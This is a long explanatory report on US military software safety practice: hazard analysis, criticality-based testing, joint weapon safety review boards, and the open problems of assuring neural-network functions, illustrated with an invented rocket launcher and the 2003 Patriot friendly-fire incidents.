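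The 2018 guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities supplies much of the missing detail for software. It divides the work into 13 tasks, from planning to support after the weapon enters service, and an appendix shows which activities each level of rigor requires. Programs may adapt the list if they justify the changes and the customer approves them. The guide warns that cuts made to save money or time will probably increase risk or make it harder to satisfy the reviewers.

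The first two tasks are planning. The government writes the safety work it wants into the contract, and then the developer writes its own plan, including a table of the activities required at each level. Programmers and testers help write this table because they will do much of the work.

#### Functional hazard analysis

After a preliminary look at the hazards, engineers list everything the system can do, including things nobody asked for. This matters most with off-the-shelf parts, which may have functions that the weapon's own specifications don't list. For each function, they consider what would happen if it did not run when needed, or ran incorrectly, out of sequence or at the wrong time. They record the worst credible result, find which functions the software performs, and assign each of those a control category and an index.

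The analysis depends on dividing the system into functions of a sensible size. Whitford considers "perform a Standard Missile engagement" too broad for one analysis and "close the K1 relay" too narrow, while "arm the missile booster" is about right. Some functions, such as "safe the weapon," are dangerous when they fail to run, and others, such as "arm the warhead," are dangerous when they run unexpectedly.

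#### Requirements tracing

Engineers next label the written software requirements that affect safety. Some add to the danger, such as a requirement to issue a fire command. Others reduce it, such as a rule that the launcher must ignore launch commands unless the weapon control system has put it in tactical mode. The engineers also add any protection that the hazard analysis calls for but the requirements lack.

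They then trace each safety requirement from the hazard to the part of the design that deals with it, to the code, to a test, and back to the hazard record. For the launcher, a reviewer could start with "rocket fires during loading" and find the test showing that the software ignores a fire command outside tactical mode. A gap in the chain might mean that nobody wrote the protection or that nobody tested it. Tracing also exposes vague requirements early, which is useful because unclear, wrong or missing requirements cause most software defects, according to the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities.

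Tracing cannot show that the engineers thought of every hazard. A hazard missing from the original list will have no requirement and no test, but every chain in the file may still look complete.

#### Code-level analysis

Only software with an index of 1 must go through code-level analysis. Analysts identify the modules that carry out the dangerous function, then use a checklist to determine whether the programmer interpreted the requirements correctly, whether the code contains unused sections or unintended functions, and whether two processes could corrupt the same data or block each other forever. This analysis requires identifying the lines of code responsible for a function, which is not possible with a neural network.

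Whitford gives an example of a flaw that a careful reader might find. A crew can block a weapon from firing for 20 seconds at a time, and sends a new blocking command just as the old one runs out. One part of the program detects that the old timer has expired and begins to lift the block. Before it finishes, a part with higher priority interrupts it, receives the new command, sets the block again and starts a new timer. The first part then resumes where it left off and lifts the block, so the software can fire the weapon even though the crew has just ordered it not to fire.

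Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, because it occurs only when the new command arrives within a tiny fraction of a second. The fix is to give each timer its command's time stamp and let it lift the block only if no newer command has arrived. The program also needs a lock that prevents one part from changing the setting while another is using it.

#### Testing and the final rating

The guide requires more thorough tests as the index approaches 1. Suppose the launcher's software should fire only if it is in tactical mode, the officer has turned the key and the loaders are clear. For index 3, the tests must run every line of code at least once, and one test with all three conditions met could run the line that fires the rocket.

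For index 2, the tests must also make each condition true at least once and false at least once, and produce both decisions, to fire and not to fire. Two tests could be enough, one with all three conditions met and one with none. For index 1, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions met and three that each leave a different condition unmet.

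The extra tests can catch dangerous mistakes. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of the last "and", the software would still give the right answer when all the conditions were met and when none were. But the tests for index 1 would have to include a case with the launcher in tactical mode, the key turned and the loaders still beside the rocket. In that case the software would issue the fire command, and the testers would find the mistake.

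In the final rating, safety engineers count as remaining risk any protections that the programmers postponed or rejected. The developer's own staff do most of the work that the guide describes. Even for index 1, the guide calls for independent reviews of the requirements, design and code only if the customer asks for them. Unless the contract includes them, a safety board may be the first group outside the program to examine the evidence.

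## Taking a weapon through a safety board

Suppose the Army wants to mount the Navy's rocket launcher on trucks. Two services would then store and handle the same weapon, so it would need a joint review, in which the services' boards meet and issue one set of findings. The steps for a joint review come from the Department of Defense's manual *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014, amended 2018). A launcher for the Navy alone would go only to the Navy's board, which follows similar steps.

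Joint reviews are useful because a weapon that is safe on land may not be safe on a ship, and someone reviewing it only for use on land has little reason to check for shipboard hazards. In September 1994 the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* took 53 Army helicopters aboard. The Ordnance Safety and Security Activity recounted in 2005 that the Navy barred the Army's thermite grenades because there were too many for the ship's jettison locker, and that the Army's wooden pallets and boxes were a fire risk. The crew also had to shut down some of the ship's antennas until the Cobra attack helicopters had left.

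### When a program needs a review

A program must have a joint review before a service fields the weapon or uses it in operations. The Department of Defense also suggests holding reviews around a program's three main approvals, Milestones A, B and C. Broadly, A lets the program develop its technology, B starts the full design of the weapon, and C starts production. Other suitable times are the main design reviews, the decision to produce at full rate, and any test in flight, on a ship or with the weapon's intended users. A later change that could affect safety also calls for a review.

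*Department of the Navy Risk Management Program* (Kratovil, 1998) describes four safety reviews as the Navy's ideal. Kratovil, who ran the Navy's weapons and explosives safety office, wrote that reviews typically took place early in development, before testing on a ship, and before the technical and operational evaluations. Programs that skipped or compressed these stages were still supposed to come to the board as early as possible and before shipboard testing.

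Acting on a review costs less when the review comes early. While the launcher is still a set of drawings, the board can recommend an interrupter and the designers can make room for it. Once the Navy has installed a hundred launchers, following the same recommendation means refitting all of them, and the program manager has a much stronger reason to argue that the risk is acceptable.

### Who sits on the board

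The Navy's board first met on 22 May 1968 to review the exploder of the Mark 48 torpedo. Thirty years later it was formally reviewing about 55 systems a year and helping many more programs by phone, letter or informal meeting. Under its charter, members must have no responsibility for designing, producing or using the system under review. The board could call on specialists in subjects such as software and the disposal of old munitions.

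This independence has limits. The program office produces all the data that the board reviews, so even when the board questions a test, it relies on the program's account of it. Some members also advise the programs they will later judge. According to the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center's web page *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*, the center has a seat on the board and also suggests improvements to programs' safety documents, including their hazard lists. Early advice probably saves time, but a reviewer who helped improve a hazard list may be slower to notice what is missing from it.

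### The request and the data package

The process starts when the program's system safety lead, who runs its safety work for the program manager, contacts the safety review coordinator of the service in charge of the purchase. For the launcher, this is the Navy's coordinator, who decides whether the weapon needs a joint review and consults the other services about what kind.

The program manager or deputy then writes to the chair of the Navy's board. The letter identifies the weapon and its software versions, explains the purpose of the review, and mentions any secrecy restrictions or urgent deadlines. The version numbers matter because software can change in an afternoon. If the letter and the tests cover version 3.2 of the launcher's software, but the programmers move to version 3.3 before the meeting, the board will be examining evidence about software the program no longer plans to use.

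The amount of evidence a program needs also depends on what it asks the board to concur with. Starting production requires far more evidence than holding a single sea trial.

At least 45 days before the meeting, the program sends in its safety data package, the file of hazard analyses, test results and open problems that the boards use as their main evidence. The program manager should approve it first. A guide that the Department of Defense published with the services' boards calls for a summary of about one page, including the lead safety engineer's conclusions and concerns, followed by a description of the weapon and its safety devices. The program then describes the weapon's working life in order, from storage to target, including every function that matters to safety.

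The program also describes the analyses it has finished and those it still plans. It reports how many hazards it has at each risk level, which remain open, and who has signed for the risks already accepted. It includes findings from earlier reviews, with plans for closing them.

For each test, the program reports how many weapons it tested, how closely they matched the production version, and anything unexpected that happened. In the guide's invented example, testers burn two missiles with dummy warheads in a fire pit. One rocket motor ruptures and stays in the pit, and the other missile takes off and lands 1,000 feet away. A ship's captain most needs to know that a burning missile can take off, and a summary that gave only the number of missiles tested would leave that out.

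A reviewer who considers hazards one at a time can also miss a large total risk. Caro advised programs to have a strategy for the combined risk when many hazards can lead to the same mishap. Suppose the launcher has ten separate faults that could each ignite a rocket beside the loaders, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of doing so during the launcher's life. Each fault is rated 1E, or Medium, and the program manager may accept its risk. Together they have a chance of about 1 in 200,000, which would be rated 1D, or Serious.

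### The software panel

The main board has too little time to examine software closely, so a specialist panel reviews it first. *Effective Programmatic Software Safety Strategy for US Navy Gun System Acquisition Programs* (Rivera, Luqi and Berzins, 2009) describes the Navy's panel. The panel has a chair, at least two other members, and technical advisers whom the chair picks. The Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren division runs it. For a joint weapon, the services' software panels can meet together.

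The panel concentrates on how the developer builds and changes the software, and whether these methods would reveal a dangerous mistake. For the launcher, it might ask whether a safety engineer sits on the group that approves code changes, and whether anyone checks new trouble reports for hazards. The developer submits its plans for writing, building and testing the software, along with the hazard tracking system and a schedule of safety work. The developer must also present the risks at every stage of the software's life and explain how it will reduce each one.

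Rivera and colleagues report that the panel finds issues in the "vast majority" of systems it sees. The program has to address those issues before the board will concur with the program as a whole. The panel presents its recommendations to the program at the end of its meeting, but they become official only when the main board endorses them. The board may also change or reject them.

A sister panel reviews fuzes, the devices that set off a warhead. In a 2011 briefing, Soto, one of the panel's 14 listed members, explained that the Navy created such panels in the late 1980s to allow deeper review and save the main board time. The fuze panel wanted data 21 days in advance. It spent up to six hours reviewing a design and at least two more discussing it in private. It judged designs against the newest edition of each safety standard, so a program could fall out of compliance without changing anything.

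The main data package should list the panel's open findings, so the panel needs to meet well before the package is due. If the software panel kept to the fuze panel's 21 days, a review of the launcher at the end of October might run as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July | The program sends its software documents to the panel |
| 20 August | The software panel meets and gives its draft findings |
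| 14 September | The safety data package is due, 45 days before the main review |
| 15 October | The slides are due, two weeks before the review |
| 29 October | The program presents to the boards and receives draft findings |

The program therefore needs its software evidence three months before the decision meeting. It also has only 25 days to respond to the panel before the main package is due, which is enough time to correct a document but probably not to redesign and retest a firing circuit.

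### The meeting and the findings

The program manager or a representative gets about two hours to present the technical case. At the Navy's own board, that time had to include questions. A court reporter made a transcript and the Navy issued official minutes, so any later dispute about what the program had told the board could be checked against the record.

The boards can meet in person, by video or by telephone, or they can review the package by correspondence and reply within 45 days of receiving it. The services' coordinators choose the format with the program's safety lead, based partly on the weapon's complexity, the urgency and the level of secrecy. Correspondence suits small questions, but members cannot see whether an engineer can answer a follow-up.

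After the presentation, members discuss the case among themselves. If the meeting is in person, by video or by telephone, they give the program draft findings the same day, and a formal letter follows. The boards must give reasons for their findings. If the Navy's board holds a position that the Army's does not share, the letter records it separately so that objections aren't hidden for the sake of a single answer.

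For the launcher, one finding might be, "Demonstrate by test that the software rejects a fire command when the loader sensor has lost power." This identifies a gap and the evidence that would fill it. "Improve software safety" would be of little use as a finding, because the program and the board could argue indefinitely about whether the program had done it.

A program may receive a finding because it did the work but forgot to include the report, so a finding does not always mean that the design is dangerous. But if a design fails to meet a safety requirement, the program has to treat the failure like any other hazard, through every step up to the signed acceptance of the remaining risk.

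### Closing a finding

Findings achieve little if programs forget them after the meeting. Smith advises each program to keep its own record of them, even though the board probably has one. The record should list each finding's number, description, meeting date and status, along with when the program asked to close it and how the board replied. Any reader should be able to see which promises the program has kept.

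A program could close a fuze panel finding by sending a short package of evidence by letter or by presenting its justification at another formal review. The panel also offered informal meetings to help with particular devices or ideas, but a program could not close a finding at one. Because these meetings produced no minutes or findings, engineers could ask for advice without creating a new official problem, and a program could not later claim that somebody had verbally approved its answer.

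In the launcher's case, the testers would cut power to the loader sensor, send a fire command and record what happened. If the software rejected the command, the program would submit the test report and ask for the finding to be closed. If the software fired, the programmers would have a mistake to fix.

### When the boards and the program disagree

The Army and Navy might hold the launcher to different safety rules. The Navy might want rockets that last longer in a fire before exploding, while the Army, whose trucks can park far apart, might consider the extra protection unnecessary. The coordinator first asks the boards' members to resolve the disagreement. If they cannot, the program manager may ask the chairs to meet. The Department of Defense uses almost the same steps for disputes about whether a program has done enough to close a finding.

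If the chairs also fail to agree, each explains in their own words the risk of leaving the requirement unmet and any limits the service should put on the weapon's use. The program manager takes the dispute to the officials in the affected services who have the authority to accept the risk. If they accept it, the program manager records the restrictions on using, moving or storing the weapon, and the boards receive copies of the signed acceptance.

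Acquisition officials, not the boards, therefore make the final decision. This rule dates from 2014. Under the 2020 instruction on risk acceptance, the lead service signs, so a joint program should settle early whose officials will decide.

The Navy's board cannot veto a purchase. It can decline to concur and send its recommendations to the program manager and the official who approves the next stage. Kratovil wrote that the board had neither the authority nor the wish to impede a purchase's normal progress. But the Navy's rules barred any program from testing a weapon on a ship or aircraft, or going into production, without an appropriate review by the board. The Air Force's board has more power because it certifies munitions.

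Nonconcurrence still puts some pressure on the deciding official. An official who overrules the board has to sign for a risk that independent experts have described in writing, and investigators would read that document first after an accident. Whether this deters the official depends on how much they fear an accident compared with a delay.

The limits on use can also hamper operations. In the fall of 2001 the carrier *Kitty Hawk* carried Army special operations forces for the war in Afghanistan. The Navy had not tested some of their ordnance against the ship's radio emissions, and other items were known to be vulnerable. According to the Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the crew had to restrict transmissions while anyone handled this ordnance, which reduced the ship's ability to communicate and to detect and track other craft.

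The Navy also granted waivers, including one in 2001 that let the soldiers load 2.75-inch rockets by hot tube loading, a method it had refused to authorize on the *Eisenhower* seven years earlier. The waiver may have been justified, since the need was greater in 2001. But it shows that a restriction written in peacetime may be lifted once someone urgently needs the weapon.

### Who pays, and what happens in wartime

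The program manager pays for the review, including the participants' labor and travel, and each service's coordinator submits a bill for the organizations that do the reviewing. This is a little like a company paying its own auditor, and a program short of money has a reason to want fewer meetings. The conflict of interest is smaller than it might be because the program manager cannot choose a friendlier board. The arrangement also makes the program that creates the need for review pay for it.

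Urgent wartime requests still need a review, but the Department of Defense gives that review precedence over every other joint review, provided that someone has formally documented the need. A review by telephone or correspondence may save travel, but it would not necessarily save many weeks, because the boards have up to 45 days to answer a package by correspondence, the same period they normally get to read one before a meeting.

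Giving urgent weapons priority is a sensible compromise because it shortens their wait without formally lowering the standard of evidence. However, reviews of ordinary programs may slip during a war, when the board's specialists are busy with urgent weapons.

### How reviews go wrong

Many problems begin before anyone contacts the board. Caro noted that if a request for bids specifies only "a system safety program," each bidder will propose whatever version helps it win. Navy weapons need many specific tests and analyses, and a program that leaves them out of its contract may not discover the omission until the board asks for the results. It must then pay the contractor extra or explain why the evidence does not exist.

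Other programs contact the board too late, or interpret the rules without asking its staff what they mean. Smith, who wrote a guide to these reviews as a consultant, suggested that the first review could happen even before the program finishes its safety plan, while the board can still comment on which analyses the program intends to do.

Programs also hold the meetings in the wrong order. If the software panel meets after the main board, the board has to judge the launcher without knowing whether its firing software is sound. The board can then withhold concurrence and make the program go through another review, or concur on incomplete evidence.

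The submitted files can be disorganized. Smith warned against submitting a disc of randomly named documents in no particular order, and recommended including a table that shows where the package meets each of the board's requirements. Disorganized files waste some of the reviewers' 45 days and make a missing analysis harder to notice, which could help a careless program. A board would be wise to send back a package that its members cannot follow.

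In the meeting, some presenters spend most of their two hours describing the weapon and its past tests, then rush through the hazards. Others guess at answers instead of admitting that they lack the data. Smith advises presenters to concentrate on unresolved issues, bring the engineers who know the details, and accept a finding when nobody can answer. It also helps to rehearse in front of people willing to ask hard questions, and the program manager should attend the rehearsal.

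To prepare better, programs need to learn from each other, which Navy gun programs seem to have done poorly in 2009. Rivera and Dailey found in *Software Safety Strategy for US Navy Gun System Acquisition Programs* that managers had no standard method for software safety and that practice varied between programs. Each program went before the panel separately, and managers did not know which findings recurred. If a board published its most common findings, with the secret details removed, the next program could fix those problems before the meeting.

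### Whether boards prevent accidents

Showing that boards prevent accidents is much harder than showing that they find problems. Seamans (2014), in *Inserting Safety Into the Acquisition Process*, credits Navy changes such as safety review boards with reducing injuries in dangerous work like handling ordnance. The Naval Safety Center had asked Seamans's employer, the research organization CNA, to study how the Navy builds safety into its ships. The study drew on interviews with safety and acquisition officials, but it gives no figures for the reduction or for the boards' share of it.

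Seamans assembled 11,788 records of mishaps aboard ships from 2000 to 2013, such as electric shocks, burns and falls from ladders. The study does not compare weapons that a board reviewed with weapons that it did not. Reported mishaps rose from about 2.2 per 1,000 crew members in 2005 to about 5 in 2013, but Seamans could not tell how much of the rise came from better reporting. Anyone using these records to test the boards would have the same problem.

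According to the interviews, safety was an integral part of ordnance design, but for everyday hazards such as ladders, safety staff mostly acted as consultants whose advice designers could ignore. Reviews of new ships mainly checked that the builder had followed the specifications. Such a review cannot catch a danger that the specifications don't cover. This suggests that giving safety staff a formal role helps, although ordnance would probably attract more attention and money than ladders even without a board.

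Comparing the years before and after the board's founding is no better. Soto lists a third carrier fire, on 14 January 1969, less than eight months after the board's first meeting. Exhaust from an aircraft starter heated a pod of rockets until a warhead exploded, and 28 people died. The fire is weak evidence against the board, which had barely begun work and could not have reviewed everything already in the fleet.

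Any later improvement, such as fewer carrier fires, is equally hard to credit to the board, because the Navy changed so much else at the same time. In 1967 alone it created a formal approval process for explosives sites, extended its explosives inspections to ships and opened an explosives safety school, according to Kratovil. After the fires it also began testing how munitions behave in a fire or when a bullet hits them.

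Kratovil's own figures also don't show whether the board works. The Navy received 1,192 safety reports about explosives in fiscal year 1994 and 1,409 in 1997, but most of the mishaps were minor, and the totals don't account for how much ordnance sailors handled. Personnel error accounted for 40 to 43 percent of the reports each year, and a board can't prevent those errors, though it can ask for designs that tolerate them.

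The best evidence is the software panel's record of finding issues in most systems, because it shows that programs regularly come to review with unfinished safety work. The record does not show how many of those issues would have hurt anyone. In 2009, Rivera and colleagues were still working out how to classify six years of the panel's reports, and they could not see the underlying data packages because most of the programs were too sensitive.

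The case for boards therefore rests mainly on expert opinion and on the reasonable idea that outsiders notice things a program's own staff miss. This is enough to justify a review that adds a few months when the possible accident is a fire aboard an aircraft carrier, but it is weak evidence of how many accidents a board prevents. A new board could collect better evidence from its first day by recording which findings led to a design change, what mishap each change was meant to prevent, and whether similar weapons without the change later had that mishap.

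## What happened when the method met autonomous and learned software

Programmers wrote all the launcher software described above, so an analyst could read it line by line. Suppose the Navy adds a camera and a neural network, a program that learns its task from examples, to check whether the loaders have left. When a missile approaches, the launcher fires at it automatically if the network classifies the deck as clear. The new hazard is that the network could classify an occupied deck as clear.

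To build the network, engineers collect thousands of photographs of the deck and label each one "clear" or "occupied". A training program shows the photographs to the network and slightly adjusts the numbers inside it after wrong answers, until wrong answers become rare. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says a network that interprets images may contain hundreds of millions of these numbers, which generally have no straightforward meaning. The department does not think older forms of AI, whose rules people write by hand, pose a new testing problem.

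Engineers can rate the new function without a new method. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a study funded by the Navy's Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) found that severity, control category and software criticality index come out the same whether or not a function uses AI. The launcher's network could cause a death, and nothing can catch its mistake in time, so it belongs in category 1. Its index is therefore 1, and the difficulty lies in doing the work that this index requires.

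### What analysts can and cannot examine

In code analysis, engineers work backward from the dangerous decision. On the launcher, they would reach an instruction such as "fire if a missile is approaching and the deck is clear". To find out what makes the deck "clear", they would go back another step, to a short routine that multiplies the camera's pixel values by the network's numbers and adds up the results. The routine may have no errors, but it would be identical in a good network and a bad one. Only the numbers differ, and nobody can work out why the network classifies a deck as clear by reading hundreds of millions of them.

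The tests for index 1 do not fill the gap. This decision has only two conditions, so three tests would be enough, and the Navy could pass all three with two photographs, one of an empty deck and one of a sailor standing in bright sunshine. The Navy would still not know whether the network can recognize a sailor crouching in the rain.

Engineers cannot test every possible input to learned software. Even for a grayscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 2,400 digits. Nagy and Sivapragasam accept that exhaustive testing is possible in theory for some kinds of learned software, but the computing time rules it out for almost any real system.

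Even design analysis, which the standard requires at indexes 1 and 2, is of doubtful use for learned software. Nagy and Sivapragasam list among the Navy's open questions what it would mean to analyze the design of a network that its own developer only partly understands. Engineers can examine how the camera connects to the firing computer, how long the network takes to produce an output, and what the launcher does if it receives none, but they cannot follow how the network reaches its output.

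### What the fallback rule does to a neural network

The standard assigns a risk level to unfinished work. An acquisition program can avoid that risk level for ordinary software by paying to have the work done, but it cannot buy the missing code analysis for a neural network at any price. It has to redesign the system, obtain the signature accepting the risk, or give up the network.

| The network's job on the launcher | Index | Work the program cannot finish | Recorded risk | Who may accept it |
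|---|---|---|---|---|
| It decides that the deck is clear, and the rocket fires | 1 | Code analysis and part of the design analysis | High | Component acquisition executive |
| It prepares the shot, but an officer must turn a key, and two independent interlocks protect the loaders | 2 | Part of the design analysis | Serious | Official at program executive officer level |
| It only suggests a loading schedule | 3 | Requirements analysis, unless engineers write down what the training data must cover | Medium | Program manager |

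Nagy and Sivapragasam think it is "likely" impossible to complete all the index 1 work for a learned function that could cause a Catastrophic mishap. The second and third rows depend on how strictly a reviewer reads the rules. A lenient reviewer might accept an analysis of everything around the network as a complete design analysis, in which case the recorded risk would not apply.

The rule is cautious and sends the decision to a senior official, which seems right when nobody can explain how the software works. But it treats all networks alike. The program would have to record High both for a network that had passed a million realistic trials and for one that a contractor had trained the week before. The official would need other evidence to tell them apart, and the standard does not specify any. If every AI system is rated High, officials may also come to treat signing as routine.

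The user representative must also concur, and may not realize how little anyone has examined. In a table of the people an AI weapon affects, Nagy and Sivapragasam describe the fighter who uses the weapon as assuming it is safe and "unaware of lack of safety rigor", and the program manager as under pressure to meet a military need. These descriptions are their own judgment, not survey results, but they work inside the system they describe.

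### Requirements that exist only as data

Engineers verify ordinary software by comparing it with written requirements, and validate the requirements by asking whether they express what the users want. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, point out that a learned system's real specification is implicit in its training data. That leaves engineers with little to compare the system against.

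The Navy might require the network to report a clear deck only when nobody is within ten meters of the launcher. In practice, the network learns what "nobody" means from labeled photographs. If every sailor in them wears a brightly colored vest, the network may learn to look for vests. Reading the requirements would not reveal that rule, because no one wrote it down. A reviewer tracing the hazard through the file would find a requirement and a successful test, but a large folder of photographs in place of the design and code.

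Learned software seems to have one advantage over ordinary software, whose failure rate engineers can rarely estimate. They can show a network 3,000 new photographs of an occupied deck and count how often it misses a person. If it never does, they can be about 95 percent confident that it misses a person less than once in 1,000 photographs of the same kind.

The measured error rate applies only to images of the same kind as the 3,000 photographs in the sample. Kroll and Berzins argue that a system will perform worse in real use than in the laboratory, because a finite data set leaves out some of what can happen. An error rate can also go out of date. If the Navy changed its vests or moved the launcher to a ship with a different deck, the photographs might no longer be a fair sample.

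Mistakes in data can be as dangerous as mistakes in code. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, imagine a weapon that uses radar images to find a turning point. Someone has labeled the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 meters, so the weapon will probably fly into the ground. In another example, a ship with a poor connection downloads new training data for a weapon already on board. The file arrives damaged, but the crew believes it is sound and nobody has a way to check.

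### The Patriot shootdowns

The control categories also assume that a person or device can notice an error and intervene before anyone gets hurt. The Patriot air defense system shows how this assumption can fail. Programmers wrote its software by conventional methods, so the case involves autonomy but not machine learning.

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter in separate incidents, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* recounts. Three crew members died. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

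The board named three main shortfalls. The system that should have identified friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded signal "performed very poorly". It had also done so in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense units shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators had been trained to trust the software.

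Trust made sense in the situation the designers had in mind, a heavy missile attack that left no time for debate. In Iraq, though, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. The board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

Such a ratio can make even very accurate software unreliable. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a system recognizes every missile and mistakes an aircraft for one on only 1 flight in 10,000. Over 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms and nine real ones. Almost a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft, and a crew that trusted every alarm would fire on its own side about four times. The actual number of chances for error was larger because many batteries could observe the same flight.

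An analyst who knew only that a crew was watching might have put Patriot's firing function in category 2, which requires an independent safety mechanism with time to act. The crews had a faulty identification system, weak links to other units and training that discouraged doubt, so category 1 seems more accurate for these aircraft. Choosing category 2 instead of category 1 would not have reduced the required work, but choosing category 3 because of the same crew would have.

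The board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and called the overall missile defense "a substantial success". The automation that helped kill three allied airmen also protected troops on the ground, so switching it off would have put those troops at greater risk. The board recommended more operator control, which it said would require changes to the software, displays and training.

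The crews' difficulty was not unusual. Kroll and Berzins cite a large body of research in which people supervising machines lose track of the machine's mode, rely on it too much, tire of alarms or lose skills they no longer practice. They think designers can manage these problems by planning for them. A reviewer could ask a program to plant errors in a realistic exercise and count how many the operators catch. A crew that caught 60 of 100 planted errors would leave 40 percent of the risk in place, compared with 1 percent for the launcher's interrupter.

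### The Navy's proposal to reduce autonomy

If nobody can do the work required for software criticality index 1, a program can redesign the system so that the index is no longer 1. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommend this until better analysis techniques exist. For a Catastrophic hazard, the redesign has to move the software to control category 3.

The advice was developed on an invented delivery system that used real kinds of algorithms. Two robots ride part of the way on pickup trucks, then walk to a single recipient and hand over hazardous packages. A neural network trained on computer-generated images recognizes the recipient from the side. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a Catastrophic mishap. The robots must arrive together because the recipient will not wait, and a robot that arrives late might give its package to a stranger.

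Nagy and Sivapragasam make six recommendations. Three of them add columns to the functional hazard analysis.

- The first new column records whether a function counts as AI. It scores a point if engineers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. One point is enough to require the extra work.
- The second asks whether ordinary code could do the job. If engineers already know every possible input and the right answer to each, they do not need a learned function.
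- The third asks the program to justify the function's autonomy. It must explain whether a person or a conventional device could check the result. If neither could, it must describe the function's weaknesses, its expected success rate, the source of its training data and any plans for outside review.

The other recommendations are for the more detailed analysis of each subsystem, in which engineers should sort the safety tasks by subject, check whether training has prepared the function for corrupted messages, and examine how the developer gathered and organized the data.

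The questions are useful, especially the one about ordinary code, because a program that answers it honestly may find that it does not need AI. The third column is easier to satisfy on paper, because a manager who wants the function to stay autonomous can usually write a paragraph explaining why.

Nagy and Miller worked out how a person might supervise the robots. They list each step of the delivery and rate how well the machine and the human can each perform it. They also ask whether the person can observe the robot, predict its next move and redirect it. Their control screen gives the operator seven options:

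- take over the robot's direction and speed
- see and change who will receive the package
- cancel the delivery
- check the recipient by eye
- abort the operation
- change how certain the robot must be before it selects a recipient
- switch recognition or navigation from the learned function to a conventional method

According to Nagy and Miller, human involvement lowers the function's criticality, so it no longer needs a code check. This solves the reviewers' problem, but it reduces the danger only if the operator uses the controls in time, because the network is still as likely to choose the wrong person. Category 3 also calls for several independent protections. Seven options on one screen may count as only one, because they all fail together if the screen freezes or the operator trusts the robot too much.

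A conventional device usually provides better evidence for a lower category. On the launcher, a light beam across the loading area could cut power to the igniters whenever someone crossed it. It would work no matter how badly the network performed, and engineers could test it 300 times, as they did with the interrupter.

### Fourteen tasks for learned functions

Reducing autonomy leaves open what work to do on the network itself. In *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, Nagy (2022) sets out fourteen tasks across five stages of development. (A CDRL is the list of documents a contractor must deliver.) The fourth stage is still called "code", but its tasks are mostly to examine the training data and the network's performance.

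| Task | Stages |
|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether the function counts as AI | Requirements |
| 2. Justify using AI instead of ordinary code | Requirements |
| 3. Justify the function's autonomy | Requirements |
| 4. Discuss good practice in AI development | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5. Rank the features the AI should rely on, as a baseline for judging the training data | Requirements, architecture, code |
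| 6. Group those features by importance and by availability on a mission | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 7. Discuss how to generate or collect the data | Requirements, architecture, code |
| 8. Set aside random test data before any developer uses the rest | Requirements, testing |
| 9. State how well the AI should work with missing or sparse data, then record how well it does | Requirements, design, testing |
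| 10. Count which things the AI mistakes for which | Design, testing |
| 11. Measure the trade-off between different kinds of error | Design, code, testing |
| 12. Balance learning too little from the data against memorizing it | Design |
| 13. Record the subsystem's hazards in a common format | Design, code, testing |
| 14. Discuss good practice for the chosen algorithm | Design, code, testing |

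Tasks 10 and 11 matter because a single accuracy figure can hide the dangerous errors. Suppose engineers test the launcher's network on 1,000 photographs of an occupied deck and 1,000 of a clear one. It misses a person in 10 photographs and sees a nonexistent person in 50, so it is 97 percent accurate. If they make it more cautious, it might miss only 2 people but raise 200 false alarms. The loaders would be safer even though accuracy would fall to about 90 percent. But a false alarm could also stop the launcher from firing at a real missile, which might make the ship less safe, so someone who understands both dangers has to choose the setting.

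Nagy groups the tasks into five levels of confidence. The most thorough level uses all fourteen tasks at all five stages, and the next drops only the code stage. The least thorough uses only the first four tasks. These levels resemble the steps from index 1 downward in the existing standard, and they give engineers a list of work they can finish.

The list improves on demanding an analysis that nobody can perform, but many of its tasks call for discussion and don't set a standard to meet. For example, a developer must consider whether it has enough training data, but Nagy does not specify how much is enough. The accompanying paper, *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022), calls training data the "Achilles heel" of buying an AI system and notes that there was no official guidance on its quality or quantity. Nagy proposes making an AI Development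 Plan part of the contract, which would at least oblige the developer to answer in writing.

The plan also treats deliberate attempts to fool a network as outside system safety, although they reduce confidence in how the network will behave. This follows from the standard's definition of a mishap as unintentional. The exclusion could leave a serious weakness to a separate security team that the safety board never meets.

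### The revision that has not appeared

The obvious way to make such tasks official would be to put them in the standard. In January 2021 the headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted a new version, revision F. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) quotes the draft's cover letter, which called the existing guidance on AI "woefully lacking". The letter said that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which always responds to the same input in the same way, and that this assumption no longer held.

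The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include an AI criticality matrix and an AI criticality index, but both were unfinished. Judging by their names, they would have set how much work a learned function required, as the software index does for ordinary code. Without them, the draft lacked the part that a program facing the fallback rule would need most.

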